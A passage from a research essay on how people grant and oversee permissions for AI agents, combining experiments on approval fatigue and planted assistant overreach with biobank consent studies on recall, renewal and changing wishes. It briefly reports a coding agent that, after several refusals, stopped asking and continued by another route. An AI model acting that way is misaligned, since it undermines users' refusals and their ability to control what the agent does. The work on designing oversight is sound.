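- Model review: for 44 people, a language model had already looked at each action. It let eight run and sent ten to the person, including all seven cases of overreach.
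- Standing rules: 35 people set four rules before the day began, for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Each rule was "allow", "ask" or "never". Five required actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

| | Approving every action | Model review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
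| Total time per person | 142.1 seconds | 120.0 seconds | 128.8 seconds |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the person was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After adjusting for the actions and their order, Yan estimates that they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people asked to approve each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap with model review was 14.5 points, but it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Most of the required actions went through in all three groups, so the other two groups didn't do better simply by refusing everything.

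Standing rules cut requests by about 40% but saved little time, because setting the rules took roughly half a minute. The time saved should grow over several days, since people set the rules only once.

### Why the rules stopped so little

Most of the rules left the decision for later. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Sixteen of the 35 participants chose "ask" for all four categories.

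The group faced 245 overreach actions. "Never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through. Participants received the remaining 199 as requests and approved 133. A person had therefore explicitly approved about nine in ten of the overreach actions that went ahead.

Choosing "ask" was reasonable. A "never" rule for spending would have stopped the airport ride as well as the lounge pass, and across the group "never" rules blocked 11 required actions. No task required private information, so a "never" rule there wouldn't have blocked anything necessary. Participants couldn't know that in advance, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask". When the assistant asked to read their private messages, 17 of those 23 said yes.

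The comparison between 66.8% and 40.3% isn't quite fair, because people with a "never" rule didn't see the requests they would probably have refused. Counting all 245 actions, with a "never" rule as a refusal and an "allow" rule as an approval, avoids this problem. By that count, the group that could set rules let through 60.4% of the overreach, still 20 points more than the people who were asked about every action.

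Some of the approvals may have been sensible, because overreach here means an action the task didn't call for, and a user may still welcome it. Most people in every group approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, including all 31 people with standing rules who got the request. But the gap grows when that action is excluded, to 60.7% of requests approved against 32.4%. Before the simulated day, participants had also said how the assistant should handle two examples from each category. In 56 cases, someone who had answered "never" to an example later got a request for a matching overreach action, and 24 of those requests were approved. These participants may have changed their minds after seeing the details, or they may not have been paying attention.

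Fatigue probably doesn't explain the gap between the groups. The people who answered the most requests approved the smallest share of the overreach, and 18 requests is not many. People with standing rules also spent about nine seconds on each request, while those who had to approve every action spent about eight, though they saw more trivial requests. Perhaps people who had just set rules felt they had already been careful. They might also have taken a request as a sign that the assistant was obeying them. Yan didn't ask participants why, so both explanations are guesses. All three groups reported feeling in control, with no reliable difference between them.

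The size of the gap is somewhat uncertain because of how Yan recruited people. The software first assigned people to the three groups at random, but later recruits all went into the standing-rules group. Among the 94 people from the first stage, the gap between the standing-rules group and the group that approved every action was 25.0 points, so the later recruits didn't create it. However, only 16 of those 94 people had standing rules.

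The experiment also lasted one short day and involved nobody's real money or messages, so it can't show whether people would tighten their rules after a bad experience, or whether those approving every action would still read the requests after hundreds of them. Every "never" rule blocked what it covered, so the results don't show that standing rules are weak in general. A real product would be less reliable, because software has to work out which category each tool belongs to. When Yan separately tested a model on categorizing tools, a simulated "never" rule missed 14% of the tools it should have stopped.

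### Habit and deadlines

Programmers who use coding agents see far more requests than Yan's participants did. In October 2026, Salerno and colleagues reported a survey of 115 software practitioners as well as their 18 interviews. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The true share is probably higher, because people were describing their own behavior.

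The interviews suggest two causes. One is familiarity. A practitioner who kept seeing similar requests "stopped caring". The other is time pressure. A practitioner with three hours to deliver some work described testing the result and shipping it without reading anything. Another complained of having to click something every ten seconds, which defeated the point of using an agent to work faster.

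Still, people pay more attention to some requests than others. About three quarters of the practitioners said they check requests more carefully when the agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. Someone who approves dozens of file reads without checking may still stop at a deletion. This is a sensible use of limited attention, but it only works if dangerous requests look different from harmless ones. A travel assistant that asks "Book this room?" for both refundable and non-refundable rates gives the principal no reason to check the non-refundable booking more carefully.

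Salerno and colleagues also cite a 93% approval rate for permission requests in Claude Code. This doesn't prove that users have stopped reading the requests, because a perfectly careful user would approve about 95% of them if 95% were fine. To measure attention, researchers need to know how people respond to requests they should refuse, which is why Yan's planted overreach is useful.

Li and colleagues collected both self-reports and logs in their user study of Conleash, the system that limits what each standing approval covers. Beforehand, they asked 16 people about their habits. Thirteen said they use "Always Allow" just to make the requests stop, and only three said they read requests carefully. The 13 may include people who do this only occasionally, because "sometimes" was one of the possible answers about "Always Allow".

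During the test, the same people chose "Always Allow" in 13.3% of their decisions when they used ordinary prompts. A researcher was watching over a video call, which probably made them more cautious than usual. With Conleash, they chose it in 46.3% of decisions, and 41.9% of the agent's tool calls ran without a new request because an earlier approval covered them. People seem much more willing to give lasting permission when they can see its limits.

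Security researchers already knew about this decline in attention, which they call "habituation". Salerno and colleagues recount earlier studies that found Android users paid limited attention to permission requests and often didn't understand them. Other researchers found that people paid less attention to security warnings after seeing them repeatedly, and that a warning's appearance affected how people responded.

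### Consent fatigue in biobanks

Medical ethicists theorized about the same problem before AI agents existed. In *Pharmaceutical information systems and possible implementations of informed consent*, Ploug and Holm (2012) discuss a national database of Danish patients' medicines. They argue that patients have more control if they must consent to every entry and every use than if they consent once to everything, and that more control over personal information means more autonomy almost by definition. But they warn that consent can become routine.

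In their later work on meta consent, Ploug and Holm describe routine consent as something people give out of habit, without reflection. Consent is supposed to let people judge the purpose of the research, avoid harm and protect their privacy, but it does none of this when they agree automatically. Their definition also covers refusals, so a tired principal who rejects every request has no more control over the assistant than one who accepts them all.

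Routine consent can still be useful to whoever asks for it. Thompson and McNamee (2017), in *Consent, ethics and genetic biobanks*, warn that consent can become a ritual that authorizes research and relieves researchers of further responsibility, even if participants haven't understood what they agreed to. Similarly, if a travel assistant buys the wrong non-refundable flight, its maker can point out that the principal clicked "allow".

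The theory that biobank donors suffer from consent fatigue is more developed than the evidence for it. Ploug and Holm's main evidence is a large survey, reported in *Informed consent and routinisation* (2013), which found that people consented routinely in various kinds of internet use, including the exchange of health information, and that how routinely they did so depended on the type of information. But people clicking through websites are in a different position from donors who occasionally hear from a biobank.

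*Ten years of dynamic consent in the CHRIS study*, written by the team behind a population health study in northern Italy, replies that worries about repeated requests mostly come from misunderstanding how dynamic consent works in practice. The team is defending its own system, but it has used that system for a decade. Frequency may explain most of the disagreement, since a biobank that writes once a year is unlikely to tire people with requests the way a coding agent can in an afternoon.

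### What people say they want

Many people say they want to be asked often. For Brall, Berlin and colleagues (2022), in *Public preferences towards data management and governance in Swiss biobanks*, 5,086 randomly selected Swiss residents said how often a biobank should ask for permission to use their data or samples:

| Preference | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Ask again for every new project | 39.0% |
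| It depends on the type of project | 29.4% |
| Ask only once | 17.7% |
| Not sure | 13.8% |

Older people were less insistent on being asked every time. Among those aged 18 to 24, almost four times as many wanted a request for every project as wanted a single request, while among those aged 65 to 74 the two groups were about the same size.

Surveys in other places have given different answers. Brall and colleagues cite a European survey in which 67% preferred consent for each study and 24% preferred broad consent. They report that some studies worldwide found a preference for broad consent, some found a preference for either broad or study-specific consent, and some found that people considered both unacceptable. Much of that research is American. Brall and colleagues think the results depend on culture, on how the questions are worded and on whether the respondents are patients, research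 participants or members of the public.

Such answers may not predict behavior. The Swiss respondents weren't giving anything to a real biobank, and the question didn't say how many requests to expect. Of those who wanted the biobank to store their data anonymously, 36.8% also wanted it to contact them about every new project, which it couldn't do without knowing whose data it had. People who wanted a request for every project were also somewhat less willing to donate, so the survey partly reflects the views of people who might never receive a request.

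Yan's participants overwhelmingly asked the assistant to check with them, then approved two thirds of the overreach it proposed. These choices may be consistent. Some of the Scottish biobank volunteers interviewed by Dixon-Woods and colleagues also wanted the biobank to ask them about changes they might well accept. People can value being asked because it shows respect or because they want to know what is going on. If a principal mainly wants to know what is going on, a daily list of bookings may serve them as well as a series of approval requests. If they want a real chance to say no, the requests have to be few and clear enough for them to notice the one they should refuse.

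### Asking less often

A simple response to fatigue from repeated requests is to let people choose which requests they get, as meta consent does for biobank donors. Lutomski and colleagues suggest combining broad consent with an email each time a study uses a donor's data or samples, with a link to opt out of that study. They knew of no biobank that had tried this.

In a related proposal, Yan suggests that the assistant show a short countdown before an action the user can undo, then go ahead unless the user cancels. Yan also suggests that software show people, before they choose "ask", which actions it would ask them about and roughly how often.

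The timing of a request matters too. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred to confirm steps during a task rather than only at the end. An early mistake can spoil every later step, so a principal would want to learn that the travel dates are wrong before the assistant books the hotel.

A model could also decide which requests reach the person. In Yan's experiment, the model removed eight of the 18 requests and still sent all seven overreach actions to the participants, who approved 46.1% of them. This saved participants effort but didn't make them refuse more. The experiment also provides little evidence of how reliable such models are, because Yan generated one decision for each action in advance and used it for everyone.

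A reviewing model that blocked overreach without asking the user would also block actions that people want, such as the call to the airport. In Li and colleagues' study, 14 of the 16 participants would let a model approve actions only for low-stakes tasks. When the researchers described a case in which a model would approve an action but Conleash would ask the user first, all 16 sided with Conleash. But they had just spent most of an hour using Conleash with one of its developers, so their answers may be more favorable than those of ordinary users.

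### Predicting the answer

Software could also try to predict what the principal would say. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people whether an assistant could share their personal data with a tool, such as a travel booking service, in a series of imaginary tasks. For each piece of data, participants could answer "always share", "yes, but ask me next time", "no, but ask me next time" or "never share".

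The researchers then built a predictor that combines a language model with a second program. The language model uses the person's earlier answers and background, such as age and attitudes to privacy. The second program finds people who have answered similarly, much as a shop recommends products that similar customers bought, and passes its most confident predictions to the language model.

The combined system predicted 85.1% of the answers correctly. A program that always said yes would have been right 69.3% of the time, because that share of the answers in the test were "always share". The combined system was much better than that program at recognizing refusals, but it still wrongly shared data in 15.2% of the cases where the person had said "never".

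If the predictor answers only when it is confident, its accuracy rises to 94.4%, but it handles only about a quarter of the requests and leaves the rest to the person. Its accuracy was 66.9% with no earlier answers from a person and 77.7% with their answers on one to four tasks. People whose choices vary a lot remain hard to predict. For one participant who readily shared travel and health data but not financial or social data, the predictor was right only 49% of the time.

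The test also left out every answer that ended in "ask me next time", which made up more than half of the total. Like Yan's participants, people often didn't want to decide in advance. A predictor would save them the most effort in these cases, but the accuracy figures don't measure how well it would handle them.

### Whether an approval shows what someone wants

A system that learns from past approvals depends on the assumption that people meant them. Salerno and colleagues object that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or a deadline, so software shouldn't treat them as proof that the user wants the same decision next time.

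Suppose a principal approves 30 hotel bookings but stops reading after the tenth. A predictor would count all 30 as evidence that the principal is happy with the assistant's choices, and might start booking without asking. With fewer requests, the principal would have fewer chances to correct the mistake. The record of 30 approvals and no refusals would look just as convincing a year later.

Even a considered answer can be wrong. When Wu and colleagues' participants mistakenly believed that a task required a piece of data, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time. A predictor trained on those answers would learn to share too much, but it would still be scored as accurate because it matched what people had said. Clicks logged during a busy working day would be worse evidence, because these participants knew they were training an assistant and were warned with each question to be careful.

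Software also shouldn't ignore past approvals altogether. Someone who has approved the same Monday train ticket 30 times probably does want it, but the clicks look the same whether or not the person was paying attention. Yan suggests a reasonable middle course, in which the software detects a pattern and proposes a narrow rule for the user to confirm. After the user approves several messages to one colleague, for example, it could ask for standing permission to write to that colleague, but it would still need approval for messages to anyone new. A tired user might accept this without thinking too, but the permission would at least be narrow.

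The software could also test whether the principal is paying attention by occasionally inserting a harmless fake request that the principal ought to refuse. If the principal approves it, the software would not learn from any approvals given around that time. These tests would add more requests, and many people would resent them, so they probably make sense only for permissions that could lead to serious damage.

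Refusals are ambiguous too. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues had refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued by another route. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the new route respected the earlier refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let users say whether they are rejecting a single action or the whole approach. If a person refuses a $400 hotel, the refusal doesn't make clear whether the assistant should look for a cheaper one or stop planning the trip, so one more question is worth the interruption.

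## What people understand and remember of what they authorized

A standing grant relies on the principal understanding it at the start and remembering later that it exists, and either can fail without the other. One principal knows in March that the assistant can read the whole inbox but has forgotten by November that it is connected at all. Another remembers connecting it but never realized that booking trips involved reading private email. An expiry date protects the principal who forgot, but it does much less for one who misunderstood the grant and will probably renew it under the same misunderstanding.

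Biobank researchers have studied both understanding and memory by asking donors what they agreed to. The timing of each test matters because researchers can't tell from a wrong answer months later whether the donor forgot or never knew.

### What donors remember

Researchers at Baylor College of Medicine randomly gave people joining genomic studies one of three consent documents. The first offered only public release of their genetic data, the second also let them refuse release, and the third added the option of a restricted database. *Participants' recall and understanding of genomic research and large-scale data sharing* (2013) reports later interviews with 229 participants. More than 25% didn't remember signing a consent document for a genomic study, and 54% couldn't correctly identify who they had agreed to share their data with.

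According to *Open Access Data Sharing in Genomic Research*, that 54% includes both people who couldn't recall their choice and people who didn't realize that open access lets anyone on the internet use the data.

A Swedish biobank study suggests that donors are even less aware of their right to withdraw. *Research participants' perceptions and views on consent for biobank research* (D'Abramo, Schildmann and Vollmann, 2015) describes the study's survey of 930 participants. Of these, 64.5% knew they had agreed to donate blood, but only 31.6% believed they could withdraw.

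People in clinical trials seem more likely than biobank donors to know they can withdraw. *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) pooled 103 studies and estimated that 75.8% of participants understood they could withdraw at any time. A trial participant who sees the staff every month is regularly reminded of being in a study, while a biobank donor may give one sample and hear nothing more. Contact with staff may explain only part of the gap, because the studies also asked different questions at different times.

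Biobank staff at Sunnybrook, a hospital in Toronto, discuss consent with patients in person. In *Incorporating biobanking into the future of healthcare*, Usta, Kundu and colleagues (2025) gave 100 of the biobank's donors a list of topics and asked which ones they recalled from that discussion.

| Topic | Donors who recalled it |
|---|---|
| Donating blood, bone marrow or other material | 87% |
| Possible use in genetic research | 66% |
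| Use of health information related to their disease | 64% |
| Possible use by other hospitals or universities | 48% |
| No personal benefit from taking part | 48% |
| Possible use of information from population databases | 44% |
| Possible use by drug companies | 20% |

Another 10% didn't recall having a consent discussion at all. The true figure may be higher, since only about half of the donors the researchers contacted agreed to take part, and people who had forgotten the biobank may have been less interested in a survey about it.

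Fewer donors remembered use by drug companies than any other topic, yet people in the same survey named use by for-profit companies among their main concerns. Donors had therefore mostly forgotten one of the facts most likely to make them reconsider.

People seem to remember what happened to them better than what others may do later. In *Informed consent in genomic research and biobanking*, most people interviewed six months after joining an African genomic study could describe its tests, measurements and samples in detail. But in *Participant recall and understandings of information on biobanking and future genomic research*, participants in a South African health screening program had trouble recalling the part about storing samples for future research. Some blamed the amount of information, which ran to almost 14 pages.

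If memory for agent permissions works the same way, a principal will remember that the assistant books flights, because the tickets keep arriving. They will be more likely to forget that it is allowed to pass their travel dates to another company's hotel-search agent, because they never see it do so.

### What a better form can do

Researchers have tried many shorter and clearer consent forms to improve understanding. Even so, *Incorporating Biobank Consent into a Healthcare Setting* (Kasperbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) reports that biobank participants typically answer fewer than 80% of questions correctly on tests of what they agreed to.

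*A randomized trial comparing concise and standard consent forms* (Grady, Touloumi and colleagues, 2017) describes the largest trial of consent forms, which took place within START, a study of when people with HIV should begin treatment. The trial randomly assigned 154 clinics to use either a standard form of 5,927 words or a concise one of 1,821. The 4,229 participants took a test right after signing, and both groups had a median score of 13 out of 16. About one in five participants in each group didn't know the central feature of the study, that chance would decide when they started treatment.

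The concise form still had some value, because cutting two thirds of the words didn't measurably reduce understanding, and fewer people found the form too long. But its wording was only slightly simpler, at a ninth-grade reading level instead of tenth. Sponsors and ethics committees had made it hard to simplify further.

A Japanese trial was closer to the biobank case. The Takashima Study follows residents of a rural district and stores their blood, urine and DNA for future research. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Short and Standard-Length Consent Forms* (Matsui, Lie and colleagues, 2012) compared an 11-page form mailed to some neighborhoods with a 5-page form mailed to others. Understanding, recall and willingness to join barely differed between the two groups. About a third of the people who joined had read none of their form, and the short form didn't significantly change that share.

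In *Developing a Simplified Consent Form for Biobanking*, Beskow, Friedman and colleagues (2010) reduced the necessary information to two pages and asked 56 diabetes patients what was missing. The patients could open extra explanations on a tablet and highlight any sentence they considered very important, and 34 of them highlighted nothing. This suggests that the form covered what most patients wanted to know, but not that they understood it.

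The group later tested understanding in a national online survey, reported in *Improving biobank consent comprehension* (Beskow, Lin and colleagues, 2017). People who read the simplified form did no worse than those who read a traditional one. The researchers had expected the simplified form to help people with the least education in particular, but it made no significant difference for them either.

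A newer trial suggests that some redesigned consent forms improve understanding. *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms* (Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues, 2026) asked 334 US adults to imagine joining a stroke-prevention study. Readers of the original 21-page form answered 65.7% of 14 questions correctly. Readers of a 14-page version with short sentences, tables and a sixth-grade reading level answered 79.3% correctly, or about two more questions. Readers of a three-page version in equally simple language answered 69.3% correctly, which was not significantly better than the original. Plain wording seems to help if the form keeps enough detail. However, these readers weren't making a real decision, and timers on each page encouraged them to read.

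Conversation may help people understand more than any change to the written form. D'Abramo and colleagues review a Japanese survey of 1,378 patients in which 76.8% found biobank information understandable after a personal discussion, compared with 60% after a brochure and 56.9% after a DVD. These are the patients' own judgments, which may be a poor measure of what they learned. Emanuel and colleagues write that there is still no strong evidence that videos and other multimedia tools improve understanding.

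Test scores can also overstate how much people learned from a form. In *Informing Potential Participants about Research*, people who had opened none of the study information scored an average of 11 out of 15, the same as those who had used an electronic version. Those who opened nothing may have learned about the study elsewhere or guessed well.

All four randomized comparisons of forms tested people soon after they read the form or gave consent, so they measured understanding and can't show whether a better form helps anyone remember a permission a year later. Likewise, a clearer "always allow" screen might prevent a mistake when the principal grants permission without making them more likely to cancel it later.

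### Whether forgetting undermines broad permission

The Houston and Swedish figures aren't enough to show that broad consent doesn't work, because people also misunderstand consent to a single study. The START participants, for example, didn't know that chance would decide their treatment. Forgetting the consent form matters little to the donor once a single study has finished with a sample, but an open-ended permission continues to authorize new uses after the donor has forgotten it. Poor memory is therefore a stronger argument against permission that never expires than against permission with a broad scope.

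Some protections also work even if people forget them. A spending cap still applies after the principal has forgotten setting it. An ethics committee can reject a study that a donor has never heard of, so donors who rely on a committee have less need to remember the details. In the Swedish survey, 85.9% of participants accepted regional ethics committees making decisions for them.

The Houston participants' decisions also didn't depend much on what they remembered of the form. They felt that they had understood enough, and poor recall affected neither their final choice about sharing data nor their satisfaction. Learning about a narrower option affected their choices more. D'Abramo and colleagues report that 83.9% had originally agreed to public release, but after the researchers explained all the options, only 53.1% chose it, while 33.1% chose the restricted database and 13.7% refused to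 share. Part of the change came from the original documents, one of which had offered no alternative to public release.

However, satisfaction is not good evidence of understanding. Matsui and colleagues found no correlation between how well participants thought they understood an issue and whether they answered questions about it correctly. Similarly, Yan's three groups felt about equally in control, although they blocked different amounts of overreach.

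It also isn't clear how much a person must understand for a permission to count. Beskow and Weinfurt, in *Exploring understanding of “understanding”*, describe how a panel of experts agreed on the facts a biobank donor must grasp for consent to be valid. The researchers then quizzed a national sample on those facts. About a third of the people still got at least one answer wrong after rereading the relevant parts of the form and trying again.

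After seeing these results, the panel no longer agreed on several of the "essential" facts. More than 30% of the experts now said that people who got those facts wrong should still be able to enroll. "We all kinda backed down," one of them said. Most of those interviewed still wanted a minimum level of understanding, but a low one, because they considered biobank research low-risk and subject to other safeguards. By the same reasoning, the minimum should be higher for an agent that can spend money or send messages, unless something other than the principal's understanding limits the harm it can do.

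### Whether asking again restores understanding

*Repeated Assessments of Informed Consent Comprehension among HIV-Infected Participants* (Chaisson, Kass and colleagues, 2011) provides the best evidence about repeated testing. It describes a tuberculosis prevention trial among adults with HIV in Botswana. To join, people had to answer at least 16 of 20 true-or-false questions correctly. The researchers repeated the quiz every six months, and nurses went over the relevant information with participants.

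| Quiz | People with a score | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| At enrollment, first attempt | 1,817 | 80% |
| Second | 1,418 | 63% |
| Third | 1,298 | 72% |
| Fourth | 848 | 76% |
| Fifth | 28 | 86% |

The drop at the second quiz is consistent with forgetting, since nearly everyone had reached the pass mark to join the trial, if necessary on a second attempt. The later improvement may reflect learning from the nurses, but participants may simply have learned the answers, and fewer people took each later quiz. The trial also had no comparison group without the reviews.

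A trial in Tanzania of a gel intended to prevent HIV used a similar approach. At repeated visits, staff checked whether participants understood three key messages, such as that the gel might not protect them, and corrected mistakes on the spot. *How informed is consent in vulnerable populations?* (Vallely, Lees and colleagues, 2010) reports interviews with a sample of the women at 4, 24 and 52 weeks. Across the three rounds, 77% to 93% of answers were correct, depending on the message, with no significant change over time. This is encouraging, but without a comparison group we can't know how much the women would have forgotten if staff had not kept checking.

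Neither trial involved a biobank. In a biobank study, Beskow and colleagues found that rereading a section and answering another question on it improved scores at every level of education, but this all took place in one sitting. Interviews in Nicaragua provide limited evidence about memory. *Ethical considerations for genetic research in low-income countries* reports that people who had gone through a supplemental consent process remembered more about the storage and later use of their samples than those who had gone through only the original process, which some described as rushed.

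*Equitable Participation in Biobanks* reports that supporters of dynamic consent expect donors to understand information better when they receive it gradually instead of all at once. That is plausible, but there seems to be no published test of whether biobank donors who receive updates for years are better informed than those who receive none.

It isn't certain how quickly understanding fades. *Assessment of the understanding of informed consent including participants' experiences* cites Tam and colleagues' finding that people understand some parts of a study better soon after consenting than later. But its own 15 participants didn't show this pattern, and neither did those in two larger studies it mentions.

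In Botswana and Tanzania, staff tested people, found their mistakes and explained the answers. A renewal prompt that reads "Keep travel assistant connected?" only reminds the principal that the grant exists. That may be enough for someone who had forgotten an assistant they no longer want, but it won't correct the belief that the assistant reads only travel emails. To do that, the prompt would have to include a sentence such as "This assistant can read your whole inbox, including personal messages."

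### A list of live permissions

Much less is known about how well people understand the permissions they give to AI agents. Wu and colleagues found that mistaken beliefs about which data was required affected what people shared. But neither their study nor Yan's one-day experiment could measure what people remember months after connecting a real assistant.

Until someone measures this, developers might help people more by providing a list of every permission still in force than by improving the first permission screen. People see that screen once, when they want to get on with booking a trip, but they can check the list later, when their plans have changed and they need to decide what to cancel.

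A list of permissions can also show them in combination. A person may approve access to the calendar in March, location in May and email in July, each on a separate screen and each reasonable on its own. Only a list shows that one assistant now has all three and can combine them.

Unlike a first screen, a list can also report what has happened since the person gave permission. An entry could read: "Travel assistant. Reads your whole inbox. Shares your name and travel dates with a hotel-search company. May spend up to $900 a trip. Allowed since 2 March, with no end date. Last booking: 11 weeks ago." Given what the Toronto donors forgot, the sharing should appear near the top. The principal hardly needs to be reminded that the assistant books travel.

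A rough calculation shows how much a list might help. Suppose a permission lasts one year, the principal stops wanting it at a random point in that year, and one principal in four has forgotten it by then (a figure borrowed from Houston only for illustration). Each forgotten permission then continues for about six months on average. If the principal receives a list every month, reads it and cancels whatever is no longer useful, that average falls to about 15 days. A one-month expiry date would work as well, but it would interrupt everyone who still wanted the assistant.

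The calculation depends on the principal reading the list, because every permission continues if they ignore it. The list therefore works well alongside a standing grant to read a calendar, but it is a poor substitute for an expiry date on permission to make payments.

A list also has to be complete, which is hard because the principal's permissions may be spread across the assistant's settings, the airline's website, the email provider and a second agent that received some of the authority. Old sessions can also hold permissions, as happened in Claude Cowork. If the list omits a permission, a principal who has just checked the list has less reason to look for the missing one.

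Developers could test both ideas with an experiment much like the one in Houston. They could randomly give new users a clearer first screen, a monthly list, both or neither. After six months, they could ask users what their assistant is allowed to do and whether they still want it to. Comparing the answers with the permissions in force would show how many people had forgotten a permission, how many had misunderstood one, and how many unwanted permissions were still active.

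## How far wishes and uses change after permission is given

A principal can stop wanting a permission that they still understand and remember. The permission can also come to cover things that didn't exist when the principal gave it. Evidence from biobanks covers both changes, but the evidence on changing wishes seems contradictory. Very few donors revise their choices, yet many people give a different answer when researchers ask them the same question twice.

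### How often people revise their choices

The CHRIS study in northern Italy lets participants revise some of their choices online or by phone. According to *Ten years of dynamic consent in the CHRIS study*, 22 of its 13,393 participants did so between 2011 and 2018. The median change came 18 days after consent, and the latest came after more than five and a half years (2,069 days). People joined throughout the period. If they joined at a steady rate, the average participant had the option for about three and a half years, and about one in 2,100 used it each year.

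Fourteen of the 33 changes were about whether researchers should tell participants about health findings. Only nine were about sharing data, perhaps because almost everyone was content with it. More than 98% had agreed to each kind of sharing. Anyone who refused one of the core conditions, such as storage of their samples, couldn't join. The CHRIS team warns that these choices may not last as the study grows and shares more data.

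Mackenzie's Mission, an Australian project, tested couples for their chance of having a child with a severe genetic condition. Haas, Madelli and colleagues (2026), in *Individuals’ preferences for future biological sample and genomic data sharing*, analyze the choices of 18,212 participants. About three quarters (76.5%) gave only broad consent to future research. The rest answered at least one of ten optional questions about who could use their samples and data, and for what. Of the 4,081 people who answered these questions in the online portal, 272 (6.7%) later changed something. They made 1,766 changes between them, mostly soon after their first answers:

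| Time since first answers | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Up to an hour | 1,070 | 60.6% |
| An hour to a day | 82 | 4.6% |
| A day to a month | 175 | 9.9% |
| A month to a year | 251 | 14.2% |
| More than a year | 188 | 10.6% |

People who changed their answers in the first hour were probably still finishing the form. Four fifths of all changes, including those made by the few participants who enrolled outside the portal, replaced an "unsure". Only about one in seven moved away from a "yes", the kind of change that would make a standing permission out of date. Commercial use was the only topic on which people who had been unsure settled on "no" more often than "yes".

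Some of the later changes followed particular events. In the week after receiving their test results, 42 people changed 202 answers. The project later emailed everyone that the portal would close in 92 days and that their choices would then be final. Before it closed, 43 people changed 219 answers. Each group was about 1% of the people who had made detailed choices. News of a large data breach at a phone company prompted no changes. After a breach at a health insurer, one participant made five answers more restrictive.

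It is also doubtful that the 76.5% deliberately chose broad consent over the detailed questions. In the portal, the questions were on an optional page that people had to open from a dashboard, and 22.6% of those who enrolled without help answered at least one. Another 86 people, most of whom had technical trouble with the portal, used a version that showed the optional page during enrolment, and 87.2% of them answered. The project didn't assign people to the two versions at random, and the second group was small. Still, the gap is very large, and over 90% of the portal users who made no choices had never opened the page.

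An assistant's maker could easily make the same mistake. If most people never visit the settings page with the detailed permissions, their unchanged defaults are weak evidence of what they want.

### Asking the same people twice

When people joined one large DNA biobank, they chose whether relatives could access their stored samples after they died. Researchers later surveyed 1,164 of them, and 40% gave an answer that didn't match their original choice. Some may have chosen the cautious option at enrolment and only thought the question through when surveyed, so perhaps fewer than 40% had changed their minds.

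In 94% of the mismatches, the person had originally restricted access and was now comfortable with more. That means about 38% of everyone surveyed had become more permissive, and at most 2.4% had become less so.

This is strong evidence that recorded choices go out of date, but weak evidence for expiry dates, because expiry and renewal protect people whose permission has become too broad, and most of these donors had given permission that was too narrow. A principal in the same position would benefit from being asked occasionally whether the assistant may do more. The assistant's maker has a commercial reason to ask too often, so it would be better to ask only when the principal is already reviewing the assistant's permissions.

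*Cancer patient perceptions on the ethical and legal issues related to biobanking* (Master, Claudio and colleagues, 2013) reports a survey of 100 leukemia patients in Toronto, 45 of whom answered it again six months later. Twenty of the 45 had changed their preferred consent model, but in both directions, so the totals hardly changed. Support for one-time consent rose from 29 to 31 people, and support for tiered consent fell from ten to seven.

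Many patients changed their answers while the overall proportions barely moved, which suggests that the patients had no settled view. If each patient had picked an answer at random both times, in the same proportions as the group, about 47% would have changed. In fact 44% did, or 47% counting only the 43 people in the published comparison, so a patient's first answer was almost useless for predicting the second.

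The survey asked whether people should have the right to withdraw from a biobank, and Master and colleagues report that 77.3% changed their answer. If people had answered a yes-or-no question at random each time, only about 50% would have changed. Either the question confused people or the figure is wrong.

These were opinions about policy, and changing them had no effect on anyone's samples. But people's answers to a renewal request may vary in the same way. Suppose a principal still wants the assistant but says no at one renewal in 20, by mistake or in a bad mood. With quarterly renewals, the chance of at least one refusal within three years is about 46%. A refusal should be easy to reverse, because a mistaken no ends the permission, whereas the principal can correct a mistaken yes at the next renewal three months later.

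### Stable wishes or inertia

People who rarely revise their choices may still want what they chose, or they may never think about the choice or not bother to log in. Reminding them of their choices should lead to very few changes if their wishes are stable, and to more if inertia is the explanation.

*Evaluation of CTRL* (Haas, Madelli and colleagues, 2023) describes a small Australian pilot in which 91 heart patients used an online consent tool. Fifty-eight asked for a message every time the project shared their data. By the time of the study, 50 of them had received at least one message, and none logged back in to change anything. Because they had asked to be told, their leaving things unchanged is better evidence that they were content than the same behavior from people who had never shown any interest. But the messages announced the sharing without asking for a decision, and some people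 may not have read them.

The closure notice in Mackenzie's Mission also suggests that people's wishes are stable, because it gave everyone a last chance and very few took it. The optional page that most people never opened points the other way, as does the 40% in the DNA biobank, where people's current wishes became known only when someone asked.

Both explanations are probably right about different things. Most donors seem content for research to continue, and they rarely withdraw consent. They are less settled on details they have barely considered, such as access for relatives, and they seldom update those details unprompted. Similarly, a principal might be sure they want a travel assistant for years but not have decided whether it should read old emails.

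The two readings lead to very different renewal intervals in the earlier cost model, where the best interval depends on how quickly permissions go stale. Assuming a review costs $1 and a stale grant does $2 of harm a day, the best interval is about 880 days if the CHRIS revisions capture every choice that had gone stale. If inertia hides 99 of every 100 stale choices, about 5% of permissions go stale each year and the best interval is about 88 days. The dollar amounts are invented, as before, but the comparison shows that a low revision rate alone is not enough to choose an interval.

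If people's wishes are stable, they mostly repeat their earlier answers when permissions are renewed on a fixed schedule. Renewing only when the assistant changes then takes less effort and misses few changes of mind. Scheduled renewal is more useful if people tend to leave permissions in place after they stop wanting them, because it finds unwanted permissions that nobody would have reported and that renewal on change could miss for years.

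The Australian results also suggest which events make people reconsider. People responded to their own test results and to a deadline on their own choices, but hardly at all to news about other organizations. A travel assistant might therefore ask the principal to review its permissions after its first complete trip, when the principal connects a new work account, or after a booking goes wrong, when the principal is likely to read the question.

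### When the research changes

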